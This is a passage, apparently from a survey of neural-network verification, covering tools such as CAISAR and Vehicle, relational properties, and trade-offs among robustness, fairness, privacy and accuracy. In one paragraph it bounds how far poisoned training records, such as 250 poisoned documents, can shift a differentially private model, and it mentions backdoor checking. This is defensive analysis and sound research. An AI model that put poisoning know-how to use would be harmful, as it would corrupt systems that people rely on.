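In both versions, a query can only test whether an input exists that meets some conditions. Neither version can express a probability, or state in one query that a trigger exists that works on all inputs. Checking for backdoors or group fairness therefore requires a program that calls the verifier many times.

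CAISAR translates specifications written in a higher-level language into queries for nine verification tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAISAR moves part of a specification into the network. To compare two networks, it builds a single network that runs both and subtracts their outputs, so an ordinary verifier only has to bound the difference. It can also add steps that convert physical units into the numbers a network expects, so an engineer can write ACAS Xu properties in feet.

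These additions can make verification much slower. PyRAT proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties in their usual form, but only two with the conversion steps included. Alberti and colleagues wrote a nine-line specification that two networks differ by at most 0.125, but every tool ran out of time checking it. Differential verification was designed for this question, so the failure may be due more to the use of general-purpose tools than to the difficulty of equivalence. CAISAR also does not directly support formulas that alternate "for all" and "there exists".

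Vehicle, another language, can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system that contains it, but it works with far fewer verifiers. Nomos, the language for relations between runs, generates tests instead of proofs.

Boetius and Leue extend their monotonicity check to other properties that compare runs. Besides the small fixed network in front of the copies, they add one behind them, whose output is at least 0 exactly when the requirement holds. For a Lipschitz bound K, that output is

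K · ‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

For dependency fairness, the method uses one copy of the network for each value of the protected attribute. It also covers global robustness, but it needs a verifier that can handle networks with branches. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, and the earlier examples show that bounds on separate copies can be very loose.

### How the properties affect one another

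A Lipschitz bound proved for robustness can also establish a form of Dwork's individual fairness. With the loan score's constant of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, two applicants whose incomes and debts each differ by at most 0.1 get scores within 0.2 of each other. This is individual fairness if people accept twice the larger of the two differences as the measure D. Someone who thinks debt should count less than income would need a different bound. Applicants with nearly equal scores can also get different decisions, since a score of 1 means approval and 0.99 means refusal.

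Equivalence within a tolerance preserves some properties but not others. Suppose a copy of the loan network always gives a score within 0.05 of the original's. If a verifier has proved that the original scores at least 1.1 throughout a box, the copy scores at least 1.05 there, and the approvals are still safe. But the copy may not be monotone even if the original is. If a higher income raises the original's score by 0.01, it could lower the copy's score by as much as 0.09.

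Differential privacy limits data poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, including malicious ones. With δ = 0, adding k poisoned records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(kε). If clean training would produce a particular mistake with a probability of 1%, ten poisoned records can raise that to at most 2.7% when ε = 0.1. Ma, Zhu and Hsu derived a limit of this kind in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), and found that the protection weakens as the attacker poisons more records. Keeping the 2.7% limit against 250 poisoned documents would require an ε of 0.004 per document, compared with VaultGemma's 2 per sequence.

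Privacy can conflict with fairness for the same reason. A small group has little effect on training unless its examples produce large gradients, and DP-SGD clips large gradients. Suppose a batch contains 950 examples from a large group, with gradients of length 1, and 50 from a small group, with gradients of length 10 because the model still gets them wrong. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the small group supplies about 34% of the total length without clipping. With a clipping length of 1, it supplies 5%, and the noise that DP-SGD adds can hide much of that.

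In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a classifier with DP-SGD to recognise gender in photographs. It was much less accurate on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and the gap was larger than without differential privacy. A developer who reports only average accuracy would miss the wider gap.

Making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy, even with unlimited data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) proves this for a problem with two classes. One feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but together they allow an accuracy above 99%. An attacker can shift all the weak features slightly so that they point to the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong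 feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The weak inputs in this problem are so close together that an attacker can make one class look like the other. This may not be true of photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020). The classes were much further apart than the usual perturbation radii, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on those images. The large losses of accuracy in certified networks may therefore come at least partly from the training methods and loose bounds.
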